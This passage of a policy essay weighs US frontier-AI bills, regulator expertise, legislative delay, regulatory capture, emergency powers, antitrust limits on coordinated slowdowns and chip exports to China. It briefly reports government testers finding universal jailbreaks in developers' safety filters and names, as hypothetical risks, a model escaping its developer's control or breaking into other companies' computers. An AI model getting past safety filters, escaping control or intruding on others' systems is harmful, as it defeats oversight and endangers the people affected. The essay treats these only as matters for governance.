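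| SAFE AI Act | Developer, within any limits on speed and automation | Government | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce secretary |

All three bills would leave most of the engineering to developers. Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with the race, by allowing the kind of common speed limit that Gan's model supports. It would also be the most useful against accidents like OpenAI's, since it requires tests before internal use. But it would give government staff the most work, because they would have to do the testing.

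### Whether officials know enough

Companies have most of the experts and the equipment. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. CAISI depends on voluntary agreements with the companies whose models it tests.

But government testers have already found problems that the companies' own engineers missed. Anthropic and OpenAI gave CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute access to unreleased versions of the filters that block dangerous requests. Charnock and colleagues report that the testers found several ways around the filters, including universal jailbreaks, tricks that work on almost any request. The companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards. So a public institute can be useful without knowing as much as a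 developer, although these institutes could do the work only because the companies gave them access.

A testing requirement is of little use if the testing agency cannot keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework under which CAISI must evaluate each frontier model before release, but the developer can release it anyway if CAISI misses a deadline. An understaffed CAISI would often miss deadlines, allowing developers to release models without a completed evaluation. If the law instead made developers wait for the result, the staff shortage would delay safe models as well as dangerous ones.

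There is no established market of private verifiers that could do this work instead. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must therefore do the checking at first and gradually hand it over. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that with only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. This is a good argument for the SAFE AI Act's approach, since a few dozen well-paid experts could probably cover five companies, even though no agency could cover thousands.

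Governments can use some of their powers with hardly any expertise in AI. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Associated Press that governments could limit the electricity and water that data centres use, as the Los Angeles Times reports. Such limits would be a crude way to slow development, because they would hold back careful and careless companies alike, but officials could easily check compliance.

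### How slow legislators are

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when few people outside the field had used a language model. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them after ChatGPT appeared. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of these models more than five years after it proposed the Act.

Congress has been slower. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft, then split it into 11 bills because as many as eight committees would otherwise have had to consider it. The bills that went to the House Science Committee cleared it over the summer, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor. Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process," Saxena reports.

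The November elections improved the prospects for legislation, but perhaps not by enough. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so they would need support from at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The SAFE AI Act currently has one Republican sponsor.

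Even then, most of the SAFE AI Act would take another 18 months to take effect. If it became law in March 2027, developers would face its main requirements in September 2028. Hashim calls this delay the bill's biggest problem, and Anthropic and OpenAI may each have released several generations of models by then. The bill does let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately.

Developers act faster than governments. OpenAI paused training and added monitoring within weeks of the break-in at Hugging Face, long before any legislature could have required it. The slowness of government is a good reason to want voluntary measures in the meantime, but it doesn't justify putting off legislation. Nobody is proposing to forbid companies from acting before the law does, and a law that takes three years to work is more useful if Congress starts now.

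### Who writes the rules

A regulator can end up serving the industry it is supposed to restrain, which economists call regulatory capture. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that this is the usual outcome, because a regulated industry cares intensely about each rule while most voters hardly notice. The writer Cory Doctorow has long argued that concentrated industries are especially good at capturing regulators, because a few large companies can agree on what to ask for more easily than hundreds of small ones. By that reasoning, the few companies developing frontier AI could easily capture a regulator.

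In October 2026, Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill to regulate AI developers, including itself, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill would require developers to test their models and let registered evaluators examine them. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would also override some state laws.

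Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* is much harsher and accuses Anthropic's policy team of putting the company's business interests and political risks ahead of safety. Six weeks later, Amodei was asking for a federal minimum that states could exceed. He may have changed his mind because of the criticism, or he may have been responding to the election results. Either way, the episode suggests that an industry finds it harder to write its own rules when outsiders can read the draft.

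Captured legislators can also leave strict rules out of the law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills on frontier AI failed, while more modest ones that copied companies' existing practices became law. Lobbying probably explains part of this, though a cautious legislator might also prefer rules already shown to be workable.

The Commerce Department is a worrying place to put a new regulator. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The New York Times later reported that Commerce agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed, a big Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. A spokesman said the Commerce Department had followed proper procedure.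 There may be an innocent explanation, and Lau and colleagues' account allows for one. But all three bills would give this department power over companies at least as rich and well connected as Nvidia.

Regulatory capture would have to be severe before it made regulation worse than self-regulation. A regulator that did whatever developers wanted would enforce roughly the rules they would write for themselves, which is what the public has now. It could still do harm by reassuring people who should be worried and by burdening new competitors. The bills reduce the second danger by exempting smaller companies. The Kill Switch Act, for instance, covers only systems that cost more than $100 million to train and, if sold, earned at least $500 million the previous year.

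### Powers without clear limits

The Cato Institute worries less about weak regulators than about officials who can punish a company as they please. It cites two examples involving Anthropic. In February 2026, the administration banned the company from the Pentagon after Anthropic refused to allow some military uses of its models. Export controls on the models followed on 12 June and lasted until 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

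There is no proof that the June order was a punishment, and the government did have a safety concern. But when officials order a company they recently quarrelled with to suspend its best products, without a published standard, nobody can tell whether the order is a safety measure or a punishment. In August, five Democratic senators complained that the administration's oversight was unpredictable and that its standards for judging a model were opaque (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

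Both of Cato's examples happened when no federal law on frontier AI existed. The administration used export controls and its power as a customer, and it would still have both if Congress left safety to the developers. Self-regulation therefore gives companies little protection from arbitrary government power. A statute could give them more by defining what counts as too dangerous and who may decide.

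A badly written statute could also make the problem worse. Bullock thinks that even for someone who takes safety seriously, it may be sensible to limit emergency powers if they don't trust the president to use them responsibly. Anthropic's draft limits these powers by requiring the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and by forbidding every other agency to do so. This process would have protected the company in June, but it might be too slow for a model that was already breaking into other companies' computers. Congress could compromise by letting the commerce secretary immediately suspend a model for a few days and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer.

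### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

If three developers all want to go slower, they could agree to do so, but American antitrust law may treat their agreement as a cartel, and good intentions are not much of a defence. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding to protect the public from the dangerous buildings that low bids would produce. The court rejected the argument and said that Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

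On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The case may well fail, because courts usually want evidence of an agreement, and similar public statements by four executives are weak evidence. But a company that loses an antitrust case pays three times the damages, so the companies' lawyers will probably advise them to say less to their rivals.

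Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover talks about safety. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The smog case against the car makers supports their caution, because an exemption could protect companies that used cooperation to delay safety measures.

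Guidance also has a weakness, because customers can still sue after the Justice Department tells a company that it does not intend to challenge a particular plan. Guidance may therefore be enough for sharing test methods and warnings, which hardly anyone would object to, but not for an agreement on speed. A bill from Schiff, the Republican senator Jim Banks and two House members would let companies share information about security threats and coordinate their responses, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). Google supports the bill in a statement published by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026).

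A legal limit on the pace of AI development would avoid most of the antitrust difficulty, because companies that obey the same statute have not conspired with one another. The Supreme Court also held in 1961 that antitrust law does not stop competitors from lobbying together for a law, even one that benefits them. The chief executives who want to slow down can therefore safely ask Congress for a limit, but would take a legal risk if they agreed on the same limit among themselves.

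### Foreign rivals

A national law can reach some foreign companies. The EU's rules apply to any developer that sells a model in the EU, wherever its offices are, and few large companies want to lose that market. But the EU has little power over a developer with no business there, even if Europeans download its published weights. It also cannot inspect a model that a company uses only inside its offices in California or Beijing.

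The United States can restrict the chips that foreign developers need, but its record is poor. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. That is more than four times the number of Huawei chips that Liang Wenfeng said DeepSeek needed to train a frontier model, although the chips are not directly comparable. None of the approved chips had been shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad until the department addressed that loophole in November.

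More ambitious measures need a treaty. Amodei proposes two steps between a ban on a few dangerous uses and a full pause. Governments could agree to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, or set a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, but nobody has an equally good way to count training runs. Wachter considers the necessary cooperation "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

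Until there is a treaty, a strict American law would reduce the country's lead over China. Amodei thinks slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little of that lead. This is plausible if the lead is large, but less so if it is a few months. Voluntary restraint by developers would reduce the lead just as much, and developers, unlike a government, cannot sign a treaty or stop a shipment of chips.
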